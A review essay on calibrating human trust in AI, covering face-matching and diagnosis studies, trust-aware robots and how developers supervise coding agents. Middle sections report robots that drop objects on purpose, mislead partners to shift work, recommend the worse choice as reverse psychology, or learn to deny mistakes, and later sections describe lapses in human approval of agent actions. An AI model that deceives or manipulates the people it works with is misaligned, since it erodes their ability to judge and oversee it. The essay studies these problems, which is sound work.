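People who overrule a more accurate machine can end up less accurate than the machine, and this is easier to see in a simpler task than reading X-rays. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and got 82.2% right. They then judged 40 other pairs with a simulated face-recognition system that they knew was right 95% of the time. They got 91.3% of these right, but would have got 95% if they had always followed the system.

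Before using the system, participants rated their trust in it and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10. Trust minus self-confidence, Lee and Moray's measure, had a correlation of 0.32 with how much of the possible improvement participants achieved. The correlation was only 0.18 for trust alone and −0.17 for self-confidence alone. The difference may have been a better predictor because people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too, and subtraction removes this general tendency to give high or low ratings.

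Trust helped here because the machine was much better than most participants. The same trust would have made them do worse with a machine that was right 55% of the time. Participants' self-confidence was also almost unrelated to how well they had just done (a correlation of 0.09), so those who weighed it against their trust were relying on a poor measure of their own ability.

Most participants predicted the shortfall. When asked how they would do with the system's help, 127 of the 160 expected to score below 95%, and only 12 expected to score above that. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may have known they would reject correct answers. Some may simply have doubted that the system was 95% accurate, since on average they estimated its accuracy at 88%. But their predictions for their own scores with its help averaged 81.5%, which was lower than even that estimate.

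### Combining diagnoses without asking anyone to weigh them

Another way to use both opinions is to collect them separately and combine them with a formula. Zöller, Berger and colleagues did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 40,762 sets of diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases. Five language models diagnosed the same cases, and the physicians never saw the models' answers.

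The formula gives a source's first diagnosis one point, its second half a point, its third a third of a point and so on. It then multiplies these points by a weight that reflects how accurate that kind of source was on other cases. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and embolism second, while a model with a weight of 1.5 lists embolism first and heart failure second. Embolism gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1 and heart failure gets 0.75, so embolism comes first in the combined list.

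Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only one kind. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the better models also raised accuracy, so the number of opinions does not explain the gain.

The formula doesn't correct for shared evidence, but it produced a gain because the physicians and models often failed on different cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician supplied it in 30% to 38% of those. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models supplied it in 31% to 51% of those.

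Agarwal and colleagues found a similar but smaller potential gain among their radiologists. The AUC, which here measures how well the probabilities separate patients with a finding from those without, was 0.85 for the AI alone and 0.88 for a statistical combination of the AI's predictions with radiologists' unaided ones. One reason the gain was no larger may be that the AI and the radiologists used overlapping evidence.

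The method saves no time, because a physician still has to work through the whole case without help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also notes that the study used written cases, not real patients. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models will probably miss fewer diagnoses, which would leave less for physicians to add.

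### Which comparison matters?

Beating the better member is a hard test, and many users of AI don't need to pass it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it makes sense to compare the pair with the person alone where law, ethics or safety prevents a machine from deciding. A clinic that must have a doctor make every diagnosis can choose only between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it. For that clinic, the rise from 65% to 75% in the simulated consultations would be a good reason to use the AI, even if the AI would have scored 85% alone.

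Comparing a pair with its better member is also slightly unfair to the pair. Researchers pick the better member after measuring both, so they are more likely to pick one whose score was raised by luck. This makes the standard slightly too high when person and machine are about equally good, but it can't explain cases like the face-matching one, where the machine was far ahead.

Both meta-analyses found that people do better on average with AI than alone, which is an easier test than outperforming the better of the two. But the chest radiologists did no better with AI, and the physicians in the 2024 trial barely improved. Improvement may also be weak evidence of what the person contributes, since anyone who judges 55% of hotel reviews correctly will improve by copying an AI that judges 73% correctly.

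The easier test also does not help anyone decide whether a person should have the final say. If border officers behaved like the participants in the face-matching study, letting them overrule the system would lower its accuracy from 95% to about 91%. A government might still want an officer at the gate to answer for the decision or to deal with a traveller whose passport photograph is damaged, but it could not justify the arrangement by claiming that the officer makes the matching more accurate.

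## A table-clearing robot that estimates its partner's trust

The AI in the radiology experiment showed every radiologist the same prediction, whether or not they trusted it. A machine could instead estimate how much its partner trusts it and act accordingly. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues programmed a robot arm to do this while clearing a table. In one of their studies, people new to the robot stopped it from moving a wine glass that it was able to carry.

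### The task and the hidden variable

The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot reaches for one object, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. This goes on until the table is clear. The team's score depends on the object and what happens to it.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
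| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores determine when a person should rely on the robot. A person should let it take the glass only if its chance of success is above 75%, because breaking the glass loses three times as many points as a success gains. The threshold for the can is 67%, and failing with a bottle carries no penalty.

The robot can't observe trust, so Chen and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a way to describe a series of decisions when something important is hidden. The decision-maker gives each possible value of the hidden quantity a probability and revises these probabilities after every observation. It then chooses the action with the best expected total score over all the remaining steps, even if another action would score better on the next step.

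The robot can see which objects are left, but it can't see the person's trust, which is on a scale from 1 to 7. It can estimate trust only by watching whether the person steps in and whether its own attempts succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that high and low trust are equally likely, and that people let the robot take the glass 80% of the time when their trust is high and 30% when it is low. If the person lets it take the glass, the probability of high trust rises from 50% to 73%. For a bottle, the two rates might be 95% and 90%, and the probability would rise only to 51%, because people with low trust let the robot take the bottle almost as often as people with high trust.

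Chen and colleagues fitted the rest of the model to data from 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. As in Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant, trust at each step depends on trust at the previous step and on the latest outcome. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, while stepping in left it unchanged or slightly lower. Failures lowered trust more when it was high, and successes raised it more when it was low.

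In the model, a person's trust determines how likely they think the robot is to succeed with a given object, and this belief determines how likely they are to let it try. The model fit people's choices only slightly better than one in which the belief never changed (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40). The trust model has at least three more fitted values, and the penalty for these under Akaike's commonly used criterion would cancel almost all of the gain.

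The model also leaves out self-confidence. Lee and Moray's operators weighed their trust in the controller against their trust in themselves, but in this model a person who steps in never drops anything. In practice, someone with shaky hands might sensibly let the robot move the glass even if they hardly trust it.

### Why a bottle should come first

A simplified version with one bottle, one glass and invented probabilities shows why the order matters. The robot never drops anything, and the person lets it take the bottle 90% of the time. They let it take the glass 40% of the time at first, but 70% after seeing it carry the bottle.

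If the robot starts with the glass, the team expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points from the glass and 0.9 from the bottle, or 2.1 in total. If it starts with the bottle, the team still expects 0.9 points from the bottle. The chance that the person then lets the robot take the glass is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 67%, which adds an expected 2.01 points and brings the total to 2.91. A robot that ignored trust would have no reason to put the bottle first.

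### Two experiments with a robot that never failed

Chen and colleagues compared their robot with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-estimating robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. It had no access to people's trust ratings. Both robots always succeeded, so the team lost points whenever a person stepped in.

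In the online experiment, 201 people worked with videos of one robot or the other. Teams with the trust-estimating robot scored significantly higher, and people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real robot, ten in each group. Nobody stopped the trust-estimating robot from taking the can, and people stepped in for the glass 71% less often than with the other robot.

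However, average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more, so people who did let the other robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once. This is plausible, but it makes it harder to show that higher trust reduced the interventions.

The experiments also provide little evidence that the robot needed to estimate each person's trust. A robot that always started with the least risky object would probably have done about as well. Estimating trust is more useful when the best action differs between partners, as it can when the robot sometimes fails.

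### When lowering trust improves the score

Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90% of the time. If the person lets this robot take the glass, the team loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. The robot still has to reach for the glass at some point because the rules require it to try every object.

In the two-object example, this reverses the earlier advice. The table also includes a strategy in which the robot drops the bottle on purpose. People then let it take the glass only 20% of the time, which is an assumed figure.

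| Robot's strategy | Expected score if it never drops the glass | Expected score if it drops the glass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, then bottle | 2.10 | −2.22 |
| Bottle, then glass | 2.91 | −4.33 |
| Drop the bottle on purpose, then glass | 0.66 | −1.72 |

Carrying the bottle safely is now the worst first move, because it persuades people to let the robot take the glass. Dropping the bottle gives up an easy point but makes the robot less likely to break the glass, which would be a bigger loss.

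The full simulation gave similar results. When the robot could not fail on purpose, its best plan was to start with the glass, while people were still most likely to step in. The researchers then allowed deliberate failures and cut the value of a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now reached for the can first to test the simulated person's trust. If the person stepped in, their trust was probably already low, and the robot had no need to reduce it. If the person let the robot continue, it dropped the bottles on purpose before going for the glass.

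With the bottles' value cut, dropping all three loses 0.9 points. That is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass themselves than carrying the bottles safely would. At the bottles' original value, the increase would have to be at least 38 percentage points.

A robot programmed to maximise trust instead started with the glass, because the person would probably step in and never see it fail, and because a failure at that stage would reduce trust less. It averaged −1.65 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximised the team's score, so maximising trust did not maximise performance. The difference is modest, and Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people.

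Both scores are also poor compared with the 2.9 the team would score if the robot could tell the person to take the glass and the person let it carry everything else safely. Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure only because their robot arm could not speak.

Deliberate failure is also a crude way to correct trust, because the model has a single trust level for the whole robot. When the robot fails on purpose to lower a person's trust in its handling of the glass, it lowers their trust in everything else it does, so they judge its handling of the bottles less accurately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate trust levels for separate functions might be more realistic.

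### How a robot can take advantage of trust

A robot that can predict how its actions will change a person's beliefs can also use those predictions against them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) illustrates this with a person and a robot who set a table over two turns. Each can bring up to two plates a turn, but they can't both carry plates in the same turn. At the end, each scores one point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Each turn, they also lose points equal to a constant times the square of the number of plates they carry. The constant is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both constants, but the person knows only their own.

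The penalty for carrying two plates is four times the penalty for carrying one, so the second plate is worth bringing only if the constant is below one third, as the robot's is. If the robot brings just one plate anyway, a trusting person concludes that its constant is above one third and fetches two plates on the next turn.

| | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
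|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts as if the person knew its costs | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot plans around the person's trust | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points by misleading the person, who loses 2, and the table is a plate short.

A more suspicious person would realise that even a robot that can carry plates easily has a reason to bring only one. This suspicion protects them only if they already know something about the robot. If they are already fairly confident that carrying is easy for it, seeing it bring one plate doesn't change their minds, and the robot does best to bring all four. But if they have no idea how hard carrying is for it, they end up fetching the two plates, just as the trusting person does.

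Losey and Sadigh also tested misleading behaviour on ten people, who used a keyboard to help a simulated robot balance a pendulum. In some trials the robot helped throughout. In others it pushed the pendulum off balance at the start, because the researchers wanted people to do more of the work. People put in more effort in these trials, but the pendulum spent less time upright. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well, but were less convinced that the misleading robot was trying to keep the pendulum upright, rating this 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful robot.

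The researchers see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. In another of their simulations, a misleading robot lowered both its partner's costs and its own. A patient could also agree beforehand to work with a robot that sometimes holds back, which the person setting the table had no chance to do.

### Which assumptions lead to manipulation

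In the plate example, the robot has its own objective, which the person doesn't know, and the person assumes its actions aren't meant to influence them. Chen and colleagues' robot shares a single score with its partner, so it gains nothing by shifting work onto them. But its deliberate drops still work only if the partner thinks they are accidents, because someone who knew the robot had dropped a bottle on purpose would learn nothing from it about the robot's grip.

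A shared goal does not rule out manipulation either. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear. They share the goal of finishing quickly without injury. The robot gave honest advice when its model was that distrustful people ignore recommendations and use their own judgement. When its model was that they do the opposite of what it recommends, it recommended the worse choice so that the person would make the better one. It also steered people towards lower trust, because someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to direct as someone who obeys.

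This strategy lowers the mission score if the assumption is wrong. When people with low initial trust worked with an accurate robot and used their own judgement, the average score was −711 if the robot's model correctly predicted this and −809 if it predicted that they would do the opposite.

Leaving trust out of the robot's objective doesn't prevent reverse psychology. In a simulated game of cheat, *ToP-ToM* (2023) found that a robot trained only for team performance also used it. The robot could exploit a regularity in its partner's behaviour without representing trust.

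One remedy is to reward the robot for gaining trust as well as for doing the task. Guo and colleagues found that such a bonus mostly stopped the manipulation, except near the end of the mission, when little time remained to benefit from being trusted. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), the same researchers designed a bonus that limits how much task performance the robot can give up. At each step, the robot receives

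γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is a number that depends on the person's trust, *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ slightly discounts the future. When the discounted bonuses are added up over a mission, everything cancels except the values of Φ at the start and the end. The designer can therefore limit the loss of performance by limiting how much Φ can vary at the end. In their simulations, a robot with a generous limit gave honest advice in most situations.

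A bonus for trust has its own weakness, because a robot rewarded simply for being trusted could learn to deny its mistakes. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated that denial was the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust after a robot failed, while a long explanation worked best for repairing trust that was already low.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, rewarded a robot for the accuracy of its partner's beliefs about its abilities. In their experiment, a person and a robot collected items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The robot could not pick up small sweets, and the person could not pick up a cleaning agent. The robot could hover over the sweets to signal that it could not pick them up, instead of fumbling them.

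The reward measures how far the person's estimated chances of success and failure overlap with the true ones. If the person thinks the robot has a 90% chance of picking up the sweets when the true chance is zero, the overlap is 0.1. If the signal lowers their estimate to 20%, the overlap rises to 0.8. Unlike a bonus for trust, this reward encourages the robot to correct overtrust as much as distrust.

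The analysis included 24 of the 28 participants. Those who worked with this robot scored higher over the last three rounds than those who worked with a standard one, and they also reported more trust. Unlike the standard robot, the new one also learned what its partner could and couldn't do, so the reward for accurate beliefs may explain only part of the improvement.

### Using trust to decide when to ask for help

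A robot that can ask for help can openly avoid a task it may fail. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied a simulated robot that collects groceries from shelves. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone and lost 4 when it failed. The team scored 1 point when the robot asked its supervisor to take over, and none when the supervisor interrupted unasked.

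Data from 33 people suggested that supervisors nearly always let the robot try an easy object. With a hard object, which had an obstacle in the way, they let it try 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. The robot succeeded with hard objects 75% of the time, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt was worth about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust, while asking was always worth 1 point.

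Given these figures, the robot should attempt a hard object only if the probability of high trust is above about 73%. The researchers' full calculation, which also accounted for later objects, gave the same threshold. So the immediate risk of an interruption is enough to explain when the robot asked, although the researchers also describe its requests as a way to build trust.

In a test with 18 people, the median score was 84 with a robot using this policy and 69 with a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. People also trusted the trust-aware robot more afterwards. Luck probably explains part of the gap, because the robot's success rates would give an expected score of only about 81 even if it attempted everything and supervisors never interrupted.

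This robot asks when its supervisor is likely to interrupt it, rather than when it is likely to fail. With a trusting supervisor, it attempts hard objects without asking, despite a one in four chance of failure. That is the right choice under these scores, but the supervisor could wrongly take its silence to mean that the object is easy.

It is less clear whether asking for help builds trust. In a follow-up with 11 people who had a second task to do, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted a model in which a request for help on a hard object adds 0.52 to trust on a scale from 0 to 10. They conclude that asking can increase trust, but in the same model trust also shrinks by 8% on every trial. With a request, trust therefore rises from 5 to 5.12 but falls from 7 to 6.96, and average ratings in the study were mostly between 6 and 7.5. On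 these estimates, asking mainly keeps trust roughly steady, whereas a failure lowers it from 7 to about 6.

### Help with a better estimate of the machine's own ability

Requests for help are more informative if the machine makes them when it is likely to be wrong. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, compared two image classifiers that were each right 80% of the time and asked for help when their confidence was low. One based its confidence on the probability it gave its chosen label. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The second measure separated right answers from wrong ones much better, and the experiments on stated confidence suggested that this matters more than the overall level of stated confidence.

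Sixteen people took part, eight in each of two rounds, and everyone worked with both classifiers on sets of 50 photographs. The table gives averages from the first round.

| | Confidence from label probability | Confidence from trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers by the person | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Machine errors the person let through | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

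People trusted the classifier with trained self-assessment about 34% more in this round and 52% more in the second, although the two classifiers were equally accurate. Both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, so the extra trust seems largely justified.

The system also predicted each person's trust in the second round and used the prediction to decide when to ask. It did so with both classifiers, so the experiment shows the value of better self-assessment but not of estimating trust. The participants were engineers and scientists at the company that developed the system. They could probably have labelled nearly every photograph correctly by themselves, so the main benefit of relying on the machine was to save effort.

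Estimating trust well may require a different model for each person. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to 51 people supervising a robot. The researchers described the modelled trust response as ambivalent for 59.2% of participants, pessimistic for 32.6% and optimistic for 8.2%. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) predicted people's trust preferences from their behaviour, but the most useful signs varied between participants. Chen and colleagues used one model for everybody, and a robot that mistakes a cautious person for a trusting one could drop bottles unnecessarily.

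A recent robot decides when to ask a person for help without estimating trust. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained it on simulated exploration to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much would follow if a person stepped in. It tends to ask when it is likely to get stuck and help is likely to be useful. This resembles Lee and Moray's comparison, except that the machine makes it and uses predicted progress instead of trust and self-confidence.

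Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot outdoors while checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one with no alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules, and one with the learned alerts.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
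| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned alerts gave the best exploration and the lowest workload, but trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Jiang and colleagues did not include a robot that estimated trust, so it is unclear whether such an estimate would have further improved the timing of the alerts.

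## Approving the actions of a coding agent

A coding agent can need its supervisor's attention far more often than the exploring robot did. It is a language model that uses tools to read files, change them and run commands on a developer's computer, and a single instruction can set off dozens of these actions. Some actions, such as sending a password to an outside server, can do harm that nobody would find by reading the finished code.

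### How people hand the decision over

Anthropic, an AI company, has published the most data on how people supervise a coding agent, in this case its own Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the agent's original default settings, under which it waits for the user to approve or refuse each file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

Users can avoid these requests by clicking "don't ask again" for a kind of command, writing a rule that allows a whole family of commands, or switching the requests off altogether. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where its mistakes do little damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, 62% of users had switched the requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive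 sessions started with the requests off. Many users had also written rules that were broader than they looked. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it delete files, because a Python program can do that as easily as a shell command can.

The obvious motive for not checking each of an agent's actions is speed. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee thought that approving each step defeated the purpose of an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had grown less careful over time. This is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer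 paying close attention to what they approve.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

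Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newcomers check every action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users direct their supervision better. But the same figures fit growing complacency, in which people stop checking because nothing bad has happened yet. Complacent users would also interrupt more often, because interrupting is the only way to stop an agent that no longer pauses for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave the rise in interruptions less weight, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

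A change of settings alone could produce the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. The overall rate is then 5% if 20% of sessions use automatic approval and 9% if 40% do, even though people are no more watchful in either mode. The real gap between the modes may be narrower, so greater vigilance could account for some of the increase, but how much can't be determined from the published averages.

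The users with the most sessions may also have wanted more automation than others from the start. Anthropic's figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in the data the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

People interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), not to prevent harm. The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These are sensible reasons to steer an agent, and they suggest that people are watching the progress of the work, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would notice the agent opening a file of passwords.

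Later data give the more favourable reading some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Experts delegated more, with each prompt setting off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions led by people of at least intermediate expertise were also about twice as likely as novices' to end in verified success. But expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not experience with the agent, and a session can count as a success even if the agent did something dangerous on the way.

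### What would tell the two readings apart

Researchers would need to know which actions were harmful and who stopped them to tell whether experienced users who approve actions automatically are choosing better moments to intervene or have become complacent. They are choosing better moments if they stop at least as many harmful actions as new users who approve each action individually. Otherwise, their extra interruptions don't make up for the lack of individual approvals.

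*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between perceived oversight (feeling watchful), behavioural oversight (doing things that look like checking, such as interrupting) and effective oversight (finding the problem). In the experiment, 36 people did Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that the available checks did not reveal. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

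This is a problem for a strategy of stepping in when something goes wrong, because people must first notice that it has. A clearer display may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

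In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 203 developers to examine whether those who supervise an agent less closely in one way take more care in another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

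These findings suggest complacency, though they rest on people's reports of their own habits. The difference between code and commands may reflect functional specificity, with developers trusting the agent separately in each role. If so, their trust is oddly placed, since a developer can usually correct bad code but can't take back a leaked password.

### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

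In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and suggested that many were approving them reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate alone does not show it. Each reviewer in the table also approves 97% of requests, refusing 30 out of 1,000.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and refuses only what is harmful | 30 | 30 | 0 |
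| Reads everything and also refuses what they would do differently | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reads nothing and refuses 3% at random | 10 | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average |

All three reviewers approve 97% of requests, but the first two catch all the harm and the third catches almost none. When most requests are safe, careful reading would also produce a high approval rate. Diagnosing overtrust therefore requires knowing how many of the approved requests should have been refused.

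Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% rate at which users reject the agent's plans for a task. People therefore don't approve everything put in front of them, but a plan contains many choices, and a person may reject it over any one of them. If a plan contains 16 independent choices and the user objects to each with a probability of 3%, they will reject 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 39%, of such plans. The difference between plans and single commands could therefore arise even if users paid equal attention to both. People may also send a plan back because they have thought of something better, which seldom happens with a simple command, such as one to list the files in a folder.

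### A dangerous command planted among the requests

Anthropic also ran a test that avoids this difficulty, because the researchers knew which request was harmful. The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request on screen, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

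Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the planted command. Someone who read one in seven requests at random and recognised every danger they read would do about as well. Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the planted command at random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more requests, the late commands would have reached a less careful group, which could explain part of the decline even if nobody's attention had changed.

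A more important limitation is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had no files of their own to lose and knew less about which commands were normal for the project, so developers at work might do better. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were meant to be obvious. Developers on real projects could catch considerably more than the testers' 13.6%, and manual approval would still not be a dependable safeguard.

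Anthropic used the results to justify making automatic review the default for most of its individual and team plans. In automatic review, a second AI system checks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the planted commands. The company benefits when its agent can work for longer without stopping, and it chose both the commands and the people to compare with its system. An independent repetition would therefore be useful, though these concerns hardly account for 910 approvals. The comparison is also with typical reviewers. Anthropic's engineers wrote that switching to an earlier version was "arguably a regression" for someone who already checked every action carefully.

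### Complacency or sensible neglect?

The decline over a session resembles an earlier result from cockpit research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

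After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well, whatever the automation's reliability, so the misses were not simply due to an inability to see the failures. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that experts show the same complacency and that simple practice does not remove it.

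A developer who supervises an agent is in much the same position. They have other work to do, and the agent's requests are harmless for long stretches. Unlike the people in the simulator, who could neglect the automation by not looking at it, the developer has to respond to every request, so a click looks like supervision even when they have not read what they are approving.

Neville Moray, whose pasteurisation plant experiments came up earlier, objected to the word complacency. In a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, he argued that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Someone with several things to watch should look only occasionally at the one that rarely fails, and will miss some failures even if they look as often as they should. To establish complacency, researchers must show that people looked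 less often than was sensible, which they can't do just by counting missed failures.

The same reasoning applies to permission requests. Suppose that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, that one in 1,000 requests is harmful, and that reading always reveals the harm. Reading every request then takes 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, for each harmful action it prevents. If the harm would take an hour to repair, the developer saves time by not reading. If the agent might delete a company's customer records, the developer should read every request, or at least every one that could delete records.

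Moray's defence fits Anthropic's testers fairly well, because they had almost nothing at stake and might sensibly have approved actions without checking them. The defence is weaker for the 1993 experiment than it first appears, because some of the people given automation of constant reliability had a system that was unreliable throughout, and so had good reason to keep checking it.

Developers on real projects neglect requests sensibly only if they pay more attention when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected, as Moray's argument recommends. But Wu and colleagues found that developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven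 kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. They also found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

The two surveys need not conflict. A developer may slow down for a deletion and still read less overall than a colleague whose project matters less. People who use agents heavily may also hear of more incidents, though the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. If neglect were mainly a response to low stakes, we would expect developers of safety-critical systems to be more careful. They may have had other protections, but the survey gives no clear sign that these made up for the difference.

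More common harm should also attract more attention, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent that carried out everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately approved 40.3% of these seven. They therefore stopped about 60%, a far larger share than the testers who saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. The comparison is loose because Yan's participants had just practised judging examples and saw only a short series of plainly described actions.

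A better test would be to plant harmful requests of different severity, at different frequencies, in developers' own projects, with their consent and without letting the commands run. If developers are neglecting checks sensibly, they should catch more of them as the harm becomes more serious or more common, whereas if they are complacent, this should change little. Without such a test, developers can't easily learn whether they are reading enough. If they approve a harmful command unread and see no damage, they keep trusting the agent, and the same feedback loop as in the pasteurisation plant keeps their trust too high.

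### Is trust the right thing to study here?

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers focus too much on calibrating trust. By bidirectional alignment they mean, roughly, that people and AI adjust to each other while working out what to do. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, asks an AI which path is shorter. The AI answers correctly, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Calibrated trust in the answer would not have helped, because the hiker asked the wrong question.

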